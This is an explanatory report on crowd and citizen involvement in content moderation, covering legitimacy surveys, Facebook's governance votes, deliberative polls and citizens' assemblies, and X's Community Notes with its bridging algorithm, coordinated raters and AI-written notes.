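Zhang also worked on a larger study, *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. Each participant used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 20 possible ways of deciding whether online content was harmfully misleading. To limit the effect of whether participants agreed with a decision, the researchers told them to suppose they disagreed with it.

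| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three people from a politically balanced pool | 3.6 |
| Three people from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

These ratings are for panels whose members did not discuss the content and, if they were ordinary people, had not passed any test. The rating of a nationally representative jury rose to 4.2, the same as the experts', when it had 30 members who could talk to one another and had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning. Increasing the jury to 3,000 members did not raise the rating further. The smaller study's poor result for juries may therefore reflect the kind of jury it described, since ordinary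 users of the platform were also the least popular jurors in the larger study.

Republicans rated the best jury above the best expert panel, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated them about the same. A platform that wants acceptance from both parties might do well to combine the two, perhaps by having experts advise a large, representative jury.

The head of the company scored no better than a coin flip. The survey gave Mark Zuckerberg as an example, so the score may partly reflect participants' opinions of him. Most Americans told Pew they want companies to restrict harmful content, which is consistent with having little faith in the people who run those companies.

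The algorithm's low score is harder to apply to current systems. The survey didn't explain how the algorithm worked, and it took place three years before Meta handed much of its human review to language models. Martel and colleagues mention an experiment in which people trusted AI more after GPT-4 argued with them about a conspiracy theory. People might think better of software that can give reasons, or worse of it after it wrongly closes their account. Martel and colleagues also suggest that a trusted panel could set the standards for training and testing an algorithm, which might lend the software some of the panel's legitimacy.

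Both experiments asked participants who should apply a rule, but not who should write it. It makes sense that people want a health specialist to judge whether a post about vaccines is misleading, since that is largely a factual question. They might still want the public to set the balance between wrongful removals and missed violations. The preference for experts is therefore weak evidence against letting citizens set definitions, thresholds and penalties, and even weaker evidence on subjects such as nudity or rudeness, where it is unclear who the experts would be.

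## User votes and citizens' assemblies on platform rules

Facebook asked its users to vote on its rules three times between 2009 and 2012. Since 2020, Meta and public bodies in Taiwan, Canada and the European Union have instead gathered samples of people to learn about a problem, discuss it and then give advice. Unlike one-off opinion surveys, these exercises give people time to change their minds.

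### Facebook's three votes

In February 2009, after users protested a change to its terms of service, Facebook (2009) promised them a vote on the documents that would replace those terms. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Later changes could also go to a vote if they attracted 7,000 comments. Decisions about products stayed with the company, so users probably could not have voted on the software that ranks or removes posts.

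In April 2009, Facebook users chose between the new documents and the old terms. In June and December 2012, they chose between the existing documents and revisions that Facebook wanted. The 2009 figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) and the technology site eWeek. The 2012 figures come from Facebook's own statements, one in the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* and the other by a company vice-president, Schrage (2012), in *Our Site Governance Vote*.

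| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | about 200 million | over 900 million | about 1 billion |
| Votes cast | about 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Voters who chose Facebook's proposal | 74% | 13% | 12% |
| Votes needed for a binding result | 60 million | 270 million | 303 million |
| Votes needed for each vote cast | about 100 | about 790 | about 450 |

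Facebook adopted its own proposal after all three votes. In 2009, voters agreed with the company, so it waived the 30% threshold and treated the result as valid. It applied the threshold in 2012, when almost nine in ten voters disagreed, and called the results advisory. Reason's *Facebook Dropping Voting as Prerequisite to Privacy Changes* (2012) explains that one of the December changes abolished the user vote. Facebook packaged that change with changes to data policy, so voters could not accept one and reject the other.

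Facebook had reason to want some threshold. A campaign needed only 7,000 comments to force a vote, and without a threshold about 590,000 people could have overruled the company on behalf of a billion users. But the 303 million votes required were nearly equal to the population of the United States. Because the threshold was a percentage of active users, it rose fivefold in under four years, while the number of voters hardly changed. Facebook discussed lowering it in 2009 but never did. The German broadcaster DW adds that Facebook could count people as active even if they did not visit its website, so some of the users counted in setting the threshold may rarely have seen the site.

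Better publicity would not have raised turnout to the required level. A leader of the 2009 protest told the Associated Press (2009) that Facebook had advertised the first vote poorly. In December 2012 the company emailed more than a billion users about another vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, but received less than 0.25% of the votes it required.

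A turnout threshold also makes every abstention count as support for the company's existing plan. A user who liked the 2012 changes would have done better not to vote, since voting for them could only have helped opponents reach the required 30% turnout. High turnout is also a poor substitute for a representative sample. The 668,872 people who chose to vote might have differed from other users in many ways, whereas a random sample of 2,000 users could have estimated opinion to within about two percentage points.

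Schrage argued that the comment period before the vote had been more useful than the vote itself, because it led Facebook to clarify its wording on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliated companies. He may be right, since the 2012 votes changed nothing, but Facebook decided which comments to accept.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta began holding Community Forums in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation that involved 257 people in five countries. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that worked on the forums, found that groups in different countries favoured the same main options and agreed that Meta should act against climate misinformation.

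The much larger forum of December 2022 concerned bullying and harassment in virtual reality. It was a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers a questionnaire, reads a briefing with arguments on both sides, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. According to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*, 14 survey organisations recruited more than 6,300 social media users from 32 countries. They met by video for a weekend, using software that managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet members to talk. A control group of similar size answered both questionnaires without discussion, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from that of anything else people heard that week.

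Participants rated 56 proposals. The main question was how far a platform should police members-only spaces, which people join by mutual consent and may expect to be private. All but the first proposal in this table concern spaces with repeated bullying or harassment.

| Proposal for members-only spaces | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video capture | 59% | 71% |
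| Notify users when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Make creators take a course in moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Stop creators from making money from it | 49% | 54% |
| Ban creators from making more such spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Discussion made participants more willing to let Meta intervene, though most still opposed the heaviest penalties. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists the ban on making money among the punishments that participants declined to endorse, although 54% supported it. Nobody had published a rule for how much support counted as approval, so Meta could have treated the result as approval or rejection.

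Meta gives one example of the forum's influence, saying that it "played a direct role" in adding mute assist, an automatic speech-detection tool, to the options for creators on its Horizon platform. Mute assist works in public worlds, although the forum focused on private ones.

Later forums have been smaller and have dealt with AI products. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that people who had never used ChatGPT were much less willing than users to let a chatbot be offensive, but that the views of users and non-users generally moved towards each other. AI agents were the topic for 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa in October 2024, and for 503 people in India and the United States in November 2025. Neither of these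 two forums covered which posts a platform should remove.

### Taiwan's assembly on information integrity

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned a deliberative poll from National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, which ran it online with Stanford on 23 March 2024. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. From these they drew a sample that matched the population by age, gender and region, and 447 people attended. About a quarter of the 44 discussion groups consisted of people in digital jobs.

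Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has described the assembly as a response to deepfakes in scam advertisements. She recalls that the messages asked people what to do, and that a participant had to persuade the nine others at the table before an idea could go forward. In the official record, however, *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024), participants considered policy options that the organisers had prepared under four headings, none of which mentioned advertising. One was whether to strengthen self-regulation or government supervision, and the other three were about how large platforms should use AI to protect the integrity of information.

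The before-and-after figures come from the Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs page *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| Government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 90.4% | 83.5% |
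| Platforms should suspend users who seriously break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Support for disclosing algorithms fell by 27.5 points, by far the largest change. Participants may have learned that scammers could use the details to avoid detection, or that companies regard them as trade secrets. A survey without deliberation would have recorded overwhelming support for disclosure, even though many participants stopped supporting it within an afternoon.

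The first two rows are harder to use because people rated each proposal separately and did not have to choose between them. Since 85.3% wanted platforms to have primary responsibility and 86.2% wanted the government to have it, at least 71.5% must have agreed with both.

The ministry took the results to international technology companies on 17 April, and reports that the companies were willing to submit their language models for official evaluation. In May, the cabinet presented a package of anti-fraud bills (Taipei Times, 2024). The ministry links the assembly to one of these bills, which prohibited fraudulent content in online advertisements and required advertisers or platforms to disclose deepfakes of people. The resulting act came into force on 31 July, and the ministry applied it to four foreign advertising platforms in September, according to *Taiwan*, a briefing by the law firm Baker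 McKenzie.

Seven weeks is a short time to draft several bills, so officials had presumably begun before the assembly met. Participants strongly supported labels on AI-generated content, which probably made the disclosure rule easier to defend, but it would be an overstatement to say they wrote it. The act's effect is also uncertain. The ministry's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026) credits Meta with removing 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, but that count starts before the act did and doesn't show how many others got through.

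### The Canadian and European assemblies

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own recommendations, whereas deliberative polls measure opinion on a fixed list of proposals. The Public Policy Forum, a Canadian think tank, led three assemblies on harmful online content between 2020 and 2022, with money from the federal government and a private foundation. For each of the first two, it sent invitations to 12,500 random households. More than 600 people volunteered each time, and a lottery balanced by age, gender, region and language chose 42 of them.

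The third assembly met at the request of the minister of Canadian heritage to respond to the advice of a government expert group. It had 45 members, 39 of whom had served before. Each spent about 45 hours on the work, including five days in Ottawa. They heard from more than a dozen experts and from representatives of Google and Meta.

The members unanimously endorsed 43 recommendations, which appear in Public Policy Forum's *Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression* (2022). They wanted an independent regulator, an ombudsperson to collect complaints, and regular risk assessments by platforms. Platforms would have to take down child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent within 24 hours. The assembly proposed that platforms blur a disputed post and stop people from sharing it while the parties went to an independent adjudicator, then to mediation and finally to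 an online court. The members aimed for consensus, so there are no before-and-after percentages to show how many changed their minds.

In February 2024 the Canadian government introduced an Online Harms Act, which would have created a regulator and an ombudsperson and set a 24-hour limit for the same two kinds of material. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It closely resembled the assembly's recommendations, but the government had also taken advice from its experts and a national consultation, so it is hard to say how much the assembly contributed.

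The European Commission convened a citizens' panel on hatred in society in 2024. Its contractors dialled random telephone numbers in all 27 member states and recruited 150 people, a third of them aged 16 to 25. The panel met over three weekends in April and May. Bürgerrat's *21 ideas against hatred* (2024) summarises the panel's proposals, which included using AI to curb hate speech, expanding the EU's common definition of illegal hate speech, making it easier to trace anonymous authors, and requiring platforms to show users a wider range of opinions.

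The Commission welcomed the recommendations and promised they would help guide its future initiatives. In *Follow up on Citizens’ Panel on Tackling Hatred in Society*, it later announced an online event to explain how it had taken them into account. Officials therefore have to explain their response, which is more than Facebook's voters got in 2012, but they don't have to adopt any of the recommendations.

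A European panel of about 150 people finished discussing democratic resilience on 22 November 2026, after three sessions that began in September. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026) lists safe social media platforms and information integrity among the panel's subjects. The panel gave the Commission 23 recommendations, and the Commission has had less than two weeks to respond.

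### Who accepts the invitation

Organisers invite people by lottery, but participation is voluntary. Fewer than 1% of the text messages sent in Taiwan received a valid reply, and about 5% of the Canadian invitations produced a volunteer.

Organisers usually correct for this with quotas and weights. In Taiwan these worked for gender, age and most regions. But 88% of participants had been to college, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, well above the target of about 54%, which was set to match the workforce. The missing people may be those most exposed to scams or least able to appeal against a wrongful removal.

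Quotas for age and region also can't correct for interest in the subject. If a fifth of the public worries a great deal about online abuse, and those people are three times as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they will make up 43% of the volunteers, and a lottery among the volunteers will reproduce that share. Some of the Canadian members had this kind of interest. A former server administrator wrote that disinformation had always interested him, and a former software developer said she had jumped at the opportunity. But another member, who had quit ninth grade three times and described himself as a house husband, would probably not have turned up at an ordinary consultation.

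The organisers reply that their samples are much more varied than the alternatives, and they have tried to make invitations easier to accept. Meta offers participants devices, internet access and childcare. Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* reports that recruiters for the 2026 European panel went door to door, which may reach people who ignore calls from unknown numbers. Organisers could also ask about opinions in the first questionnaire and set quotas based on the answers.

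Even when response rates are low, random invitations also protect an assembly against organised factions, though they do much less to prevent a shortage of busy or uninterested people. A campaign group could urge all its supporters to vote on Facebook in 2012, but it couldn't get them invited to the Taiwanese assembly. Canada's third assembly gave up some of its protection against factions by inviting former members back, because the timetable was tight.

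### From a recommendation to a threshold

None of these groups set a threshold for a classifier or decided whose judgements should train one. Members of the Canadian assembly thought it difficult to define thresholds for moderation, and instead put more emphasis on making companies assess their own risks.

Two very different systems can satisfy the same recommendation. The European panel wanted AI to curb hate speech. On the hypothetical platform with 10 million posts a day, both the strict and the lenient settings would do that, but the strict one would wrongly remove ten times as many posts. The virtual-reality forum supported action against "repeated" bullying without saying how many incidents counted as repeated, or how sure the software should be that each one was bullying. In Taiwan, 87% supported suspending users who seriously violated standards, but nobody had written those standards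 yet.

Participants got closer to some of the other value choices. The virtual-reality forum compared penalties and preferred warnings and training to removal, which is specific enough for a company to follow. The European panel asked for a new definition. The Canadian assembly wanted each company to set up a committee that included people from marginalised groups. That committee could consider who labels posts containing reclaimed slurs.

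The Behavioural Insights Team replies that assemblies can produce a shortlist of options, which a platform then refines and tests. That division of labour is reasonable for technical details, since a threshold that suits one model may be wrong for the next, and nobody would want to reconvene 6,000 people after every update. But the company would be making the value judgement when it refined the option.

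A panel could avoid this by stating, for each kind of violation, how many wrongful removals it would accept to prevent one missed violation. These numbers do not depend on the model, so engineers could use them to work out new thresholds whenever the model's scores changed, and outsiders could check whether the thresholds matched the panel's answers. Members would need to look at some borderline posts before choosing the numbers.

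### The sponsor's control of the question and the answer

A company that chooses the subjects of its public forums can keep major decisions out of them. Meta chooses the subjects of its own, looking for problems that are important, difficult and broad enough to affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". By that test, the threshold for bullying on Instagram might be too narrow. Meta's decisions in January 2025 to loosen its rules and end its fact-checking programme were about as broad as moderation decisions can be, but its list of forums, updated in March 2026, includes none on either.

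The organisers mainly answer that outsiders control the rest of the process. An advisory committee vetted the briefing for the virtual-reality forum and supplied many of the experts, and over 80% of participants thought the issue guide was balanced. Stanford publishes the results, so Meta can't hide an unwelcome one. These are good protections against a rigged discussion, but they start after Meta has chosen the subject. Among the forum's proposals on private spaces, the largest reported gain in support was for giving platform owners access to video. Participants may have reached that conclusion honestly, but critics would find it easier to accept if someone other than a platform owner had set the agenda.

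Assemblies that write their own recommendations are harder to keep within their mandate. The Canadian members went beyond theirs to call for cheaper internet access in remote areas. But one member complained in a minority report that the defined topics and shorter timetable had left hardly any room for Canadian news and culture. She thought the subject deserved more than the two recommendations that touched on it.

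Sponsors have even more control over what happens afterwards. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as "a new method for making decisions". Meta now says that they inform its products and policies, but does not promise to follow the results. At the end of the virtual-reality forum, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take their views seriously. This figure measures perceived legitimacy, and participants answered before Meta had done anything with the results.

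Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that online participation can attract many people without giving them real influence unless an institution commits to using the results. Several contributors have run such exercises themselves, including the chair of the Canadian assemblies. One of their remedies is the permanent citizens' assembly in Paris, where members draft policy with elected politicians. Aytac's Citizen Boards of Governance would go further, since they could give a company orders.

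Two of the results described here became binding, and in both cases the people with the power to decide already wanted much the same thing as the participants. The terms that Facebook's users approved in 2009 took effect because the company had proposed them and chose to overlook its own threshold. In Taiwan, rules that the ministry presented as a response to the assembly became law because a cabinet already concerned about fraud put them in a bill and the legislature passed it. Scam advertisements were also easier to regulate than offensive opinions, since hardly anyone defends scams.

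Of these sponsors, only Facebook promised in advance to follow a result it might dislike, and only if turnout reached a level about a hundred times higher than any it achieved. A company would make a more useful promise if it named the proposals in advance, stated how much support each needs from a representative sample, and gave someone outside the company the power to enforce the outcome.

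## Community Notes as a working system of crowd judgement

Community Notes lets volunteers on X write short corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. When a correction wins approval from people who usually disagree with each other, X displays it under the post. Community Notes can add context but cannot remove posts. The volunteers' decision takes effect without the company's approval, whereas citizens' assemblies could only advise.

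Community Notes is also far larger than any assembly. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 2.2 million notes and about 184 million ratings, from about 1.3 million people, between January 2021 and December 2025. X publishes the notes, ratings and scoring software, so researchers can rerun past decisions and see what would have changed them.

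### How the software scores a note

A contributor can rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software converts to 1, 0.5 or 0. If X displayed the notes with the highest average, the larger political camp would usually get its way. X instead uses bridging, which favours content approved by people who usually disagree. Its model predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

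predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u measures how generous the user is. The user's viewpoint is f_u, a position on a scale from negative to positive, and f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. The software searches for the values that best predict the ratings people gave.

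The model places two people far apart on a scale if they tend to rate the same notes differently, without using any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares users' positions on this scale with the politicians they follow, and finds that the scale matched the main political divide fairly well in all 13 countries studied.

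In X's main model, a note has generally needed an i_n of about 0.40 to appear. The following example leaves out regularisation, a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero. Suppose μ is 0.2 and every user has an i_u of 0. Of a note's raters, 80% have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have −1.

| | Rating from the 80% | Rating from the 20% | Plain average | f_n | i_n | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
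| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |

For note A, the larger camp's ratings give 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1, and the smaller camp's give 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0. Adding the two equations gives 0.4 + 2 × i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.3. The note fails even though four fifths of the raters fully approved of it, because the model attributes much of their approval to their viewpoint.

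More generally, if the two camps give average ratings of a and b, then

i_n = (a + b)/2 − 0.2.

The formula no longer depends on the sizes of the camps, so a camp with 20% of the raters counts as much as one with 80%. A note passes only if the two camps' average ratings, a and b, add up to more than 1.2. Even if everyone in the larger camp rates a note 1, the note needs an average above 0.2 from the smaller camp. This protects the smaller camp from being outvoted, and it also gives each camp something close to a veto.

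### Sharing, accuracy and trust

Notes seem to work when people see them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier research in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, though they have a stake in it because they work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. Slaughter and colleagues estimated that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average, and found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Another group judged 97% of the notes it checked about COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate.

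But a note can't affect the sharing that happened before it appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that half of the notes X displayed between January and March 2025 appeared more than 15 hours after the post. If a post had by then received 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, a 46% reduction in the rest would lower the total by only about 9%.

Miller and colleagues also cite a study by Drolsbach and colleagues in which people trusted fact-checks more when they came as community notes than as generic misinformation warnings. The notes explained what was wrong with the post, so the explanation may have raised trust more than the crowd's involvement did. That would fit the survey by Martel and colleagues, in which Americans thought much less of three ordinary users as judges than of three professional fact-checkers.

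### Why most notes never appear

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed 1.88 million notes written before March 2025. Of those that called a post misleading, 12% eventually appeared in public, 3% received a verdict of "not helpful", and 85% never received a verdict. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025) report that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever displayed one, after an average of 26 hours (*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*). In English, the share of notes that appeared fell for a time, from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, according to the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA, 2025).

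Disagreement among raters only partly explains why notes are not displayed. A note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. Some notes also should not be displayed, and several people may write notes on the same post when one would be enough. The share of false posts that get a displayed note is therefore a better measure of performance than the share of notes that are displayed.

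By that measure the record is still poor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts on X that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, and found that 20.5% had a note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports a much lower figure from NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. In October 2026, NewsGuard collected posts with false claims about the American midterm elections, and only 13 of them (6.9%) had a note, which implies a sample of about 190. At least four of the false claims came from Elon Musk, X's owner, and none of his had a note.

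NewsGuard chose the posts, so its figure may not hold for all election falsehoods on X. The result also doesn't show whether volunteers ignored the posts or wrote notes that failed to win agreement. But the low figure is consistent with earlier evidence about elections.

### True claims that divide people

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

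| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared, probably because both camps could approve the same corrections.

A correction can fail to appear when one camp has a reason to resist it. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that officials had added 24,000 votes to the count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and that none had gone to Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative. One post got 4.6 million views. The claim was false, and dozens of people wrote notes correcting it, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026). None of the notes appeared, because the raters could not agree.

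The scoring model did what its designers intended. Its formula has no term for accuracy, so it treats a note that only one side likes the same way whether the note is true or false. In the simplified version, a correction with unanimous support on one side and an average rating of 0.15 on the other has an i_n of 0.375 and stays hidden. A party whose supporters rate notes as a bloc can therefore keep notes off its own false claims.

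Outcomes still differ by party. Among US posts that had a proposed note and were still online, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 12.9% of those by right-leaning users had a displayed note, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. Some of the gap may exist because left-leaning users delete more of their corrected posts. Famous partisans on both sides rarely received notes. Notes were displayed on 3% of Musk's posts that had a proposed note, and on less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign.

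The best argument for the requirement is that a correction is of little use to people who distrust its source. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles and has rated notes since 2022, supports the idea despite the Los Angeles case. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she argues that a correction from a crowd can seem legitimate to people who distrust institutions. A system that published every note with majority support would correct more false claims, but the smaller camp might soon dismiss all its notes as propaganda, including those about scams.

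Community Notes thus resembles a classifier with a very high threshold, in that it makes few wrongful corrections but misses most violations. That trade-off is reasonable for a joke with a misleading photograph, where a missing note does little harm. It is harder to defend for a false claim that officials have rigged a count, because the correction may come too late if the losing side has already stopped believing the result.

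Professional fact-checkers could cover some of the claims on which the crowd can't agree, and their work already seems to help the crowd. In the United States, notes that cited professional fact-checks appeared 21% of the time, well above the average, and those by right-leaning writers had the highest rate, at 27%. Only 3.5% of all proposed notes cited a professional fact-check. These notes may have addressed unusually clear falsehoods, so the citations may not be what persuaded people.

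### Organised raters

According to voting theory, people will sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, and some X users have apparently tried to do so. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found five accounts that worked together during Britain's 2024 election to protect posts by the Conservative Party and its candidates. They rated down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 posts and argued that no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the targeted notes disappeared after being rated helpful.

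Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and some of their objections to the notes were correct. The timing also doesn't prove that their ratings caused each note to disappear. But five accounts could plausibly have been enough. Suppose 40 people rate a note in the simplified model. All 32 in the larger camp call it helpful, and so do 2 of the 8 in the smaller camp, so i_n is 0.425 and the note appears. If five more accounts from the smaller camp call it unhelpful, that camp's average falls from 0.25 to 0.15, i_n falls to about 0.38, and the note disappears, even though 34 of the 45 raters called it helpful.

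Getting a false note displayed is harder because it needs approval from both camps. Organised groups should therefore find it easier to suppress accurate notes than to get false ones displayed. Researchers at Indiana University reached a similar conclusion in simulations with synthetic data, according to Indicator. They found that bad raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted when they made up 5% to 20% of all raters.

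People on both sides of politics have alleged manipulation of Community Notes. The Federalist (2024), a conservative American magazine, alleged that organisers on a Harris campaign chat server wanted volunteers to block notes they disliked. Its evidence came from a user of the server and doesn't show that any such effort succeeded. Indicator (2025) reported in February that Musk had said Community Notes was "being gamed".

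Influence can also become concentrated without any conspiracy. Nudo and colleagues found that 20% of raters had supplied about 80% of the ratings. They estimated raters' political leanings from which party's posts each rater tended to defend. The most active tenth was much more polarised than the rest, with a shift towards the Republican side. When the researchers reran X's software without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes that had been displayed no longer qualified to be shown.

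That is a lot of influence for ten people out of 1.3 million, though 97% of the notes survived. Nudo and colleagues call the system "structurally unstable", which seems too strong for this result. Removing the busiest raters also removes many honest ratings, and some notes may have failed simply because they had less support left. Removing the same number of ratings at random, for comparison, would show how much of the effect depends on who these ten people are.

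Defenders can reply that outsiders discovered these weaknesses because X publishes its data, whereas manipulation of an ordinary moderation team might never come to light. To reduce the influence of organised groups, X could limit how much any one person's activity counts, as Nudo and colleagues suggest. It could also invite a random sample of users to rate important notes, instead of relying on volunteers who choose what to rate. This would give Community Notes the same protection against factions as a citizens' assembly.

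### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes. People still rate these notes, and X applies the same scoring rule whether a person or an AI wrote them. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, is the first large evaluation. It covers the seven months to March 2026 and analyses 423,915 notes, of which 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464.

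| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Judged helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

Raters praised the AI notes for being direct, neutral and well sourced. Their most common complaint was that a note was unnecessary. The comparison doesn't prove that AI would write a better note on the same post, because the AI accounts work from lists of posts on which users have asked for help, while people can write about anything. The institute also estimates that sending more raters to notes by the most successful writers could nearly double the number of corrections that readers see. The estimate assumes that the undecided notes would do about as well as the decided ones, which is doubtful if many are undecided because raters disagree about them.

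AI wrote 7.4% of all notes over those seven months, but its share then grew quickly. According to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. Indicator believed that hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts, but DiResta reported in October that X ran the six dominant ones. Miller and colleagues had confirmed in September that X's own AI, the Community Writer, operates through several accounts. In June it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using only 22% of the raters' ratings.

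The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note. It then researches those posts and drafts notes using versions of the company's Grok model, including one the company trained on what raters previously found helpful. Other models predict whether raters will approve each draft and reject the weaker ones. In June, on the largest list of posts, the system drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes for 8,981, so software held back about 88% of the drafts before any person could rate them. After submission, another model uses the incoming ratings to identify and delete notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

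Miller and colleagues argue that people remain in charge because no note appears without their approval. The Community Writer gets no special access, its code is public, and people can write about any post that it skips. It also saves volunteers from rating notes that have little chance of approval. Keith Coleman, who manages the product at X, told Indicator that people "clearly value" AI notes, citing how many now appear.

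These are good answers to the worry that a machine decides what is true. But the Community Writer also influences which notes people get to vote on, much as a sponsor sets an assembly's agenda. Miller and colleagues report that for 42% of posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. They infer that human contributors saw the AI's note and felt no need for another. Some probably did, but others may not have seen the post or had time to write a note.

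The rules for AI writers also discourage notes on divisive claims. An AI account with a 10% success rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. A note counts as unsuccessful if it collects at least ten ratings without reaching agreement. An AI that kept writing accurate corrections about the Los Angeles vote would therefore be allowed fewer notes a day. The Community Writer avoids this by predicting what people will agree on, so as it grows, it may add many notes about scams and fake photographs and few about election fraud. Publishing its rejected drafts, sorted by topic, would show whether that is happening.

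It is also unclear how far AI notes add to human notes rather than replace them. Miller and colleagues describe them as additive and report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in about a year. Suppose X displayed 100 notes a day before the first AI writer arrived and 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, as it did in June, it would account for 97. The other 89 would come from humans and other AI systems, so the number of human notes displayed would have fallen by at least 11%. AI would not necessarily be the cause, since Indicator found that the number of people writing notes had levelled off at 30,000 to 40,000 a month in 2024 and then mostly declined.

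AI note writers also have practical weaknesses. DiResta built one to correct election rumours and found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her system often has to wait for a journalist to report what an official has already published. A proposed note can also do harm without ever being approved. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one that wrongly dated a video of a large protest in Boston to 2017. Screenshots of the note spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted.

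AI could instead help people write better notes. Mohammadi and Yasseri asked 893 people to write notes, then gave them feedback from GPT-4 that supported their argument, restated it or argued against it. Another 1,354 people rated the notes before and after revision. Notes improved most when writers engaged with counterarguments, but writers were less willing to engage with this kind of feedback. In February 2026, Indicator reported that X would let human writers refine notes proposed by AI.

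### Meta's version

Meta began testing its own Community Notes in the United States in 2025, after ending its fact-checking programme there. The notes now appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Like X, Meta requires agreement between people who have usually disagreed. Meta's *Community Notes* states that the notes don't replace content moderation, which the company increasingly leaves to AI, and that a note doesn't limit who can see a post. Under the old programme, a "false" rating also reduced a post's reach, so Meta weakened the penalty when it changed who judges posts.

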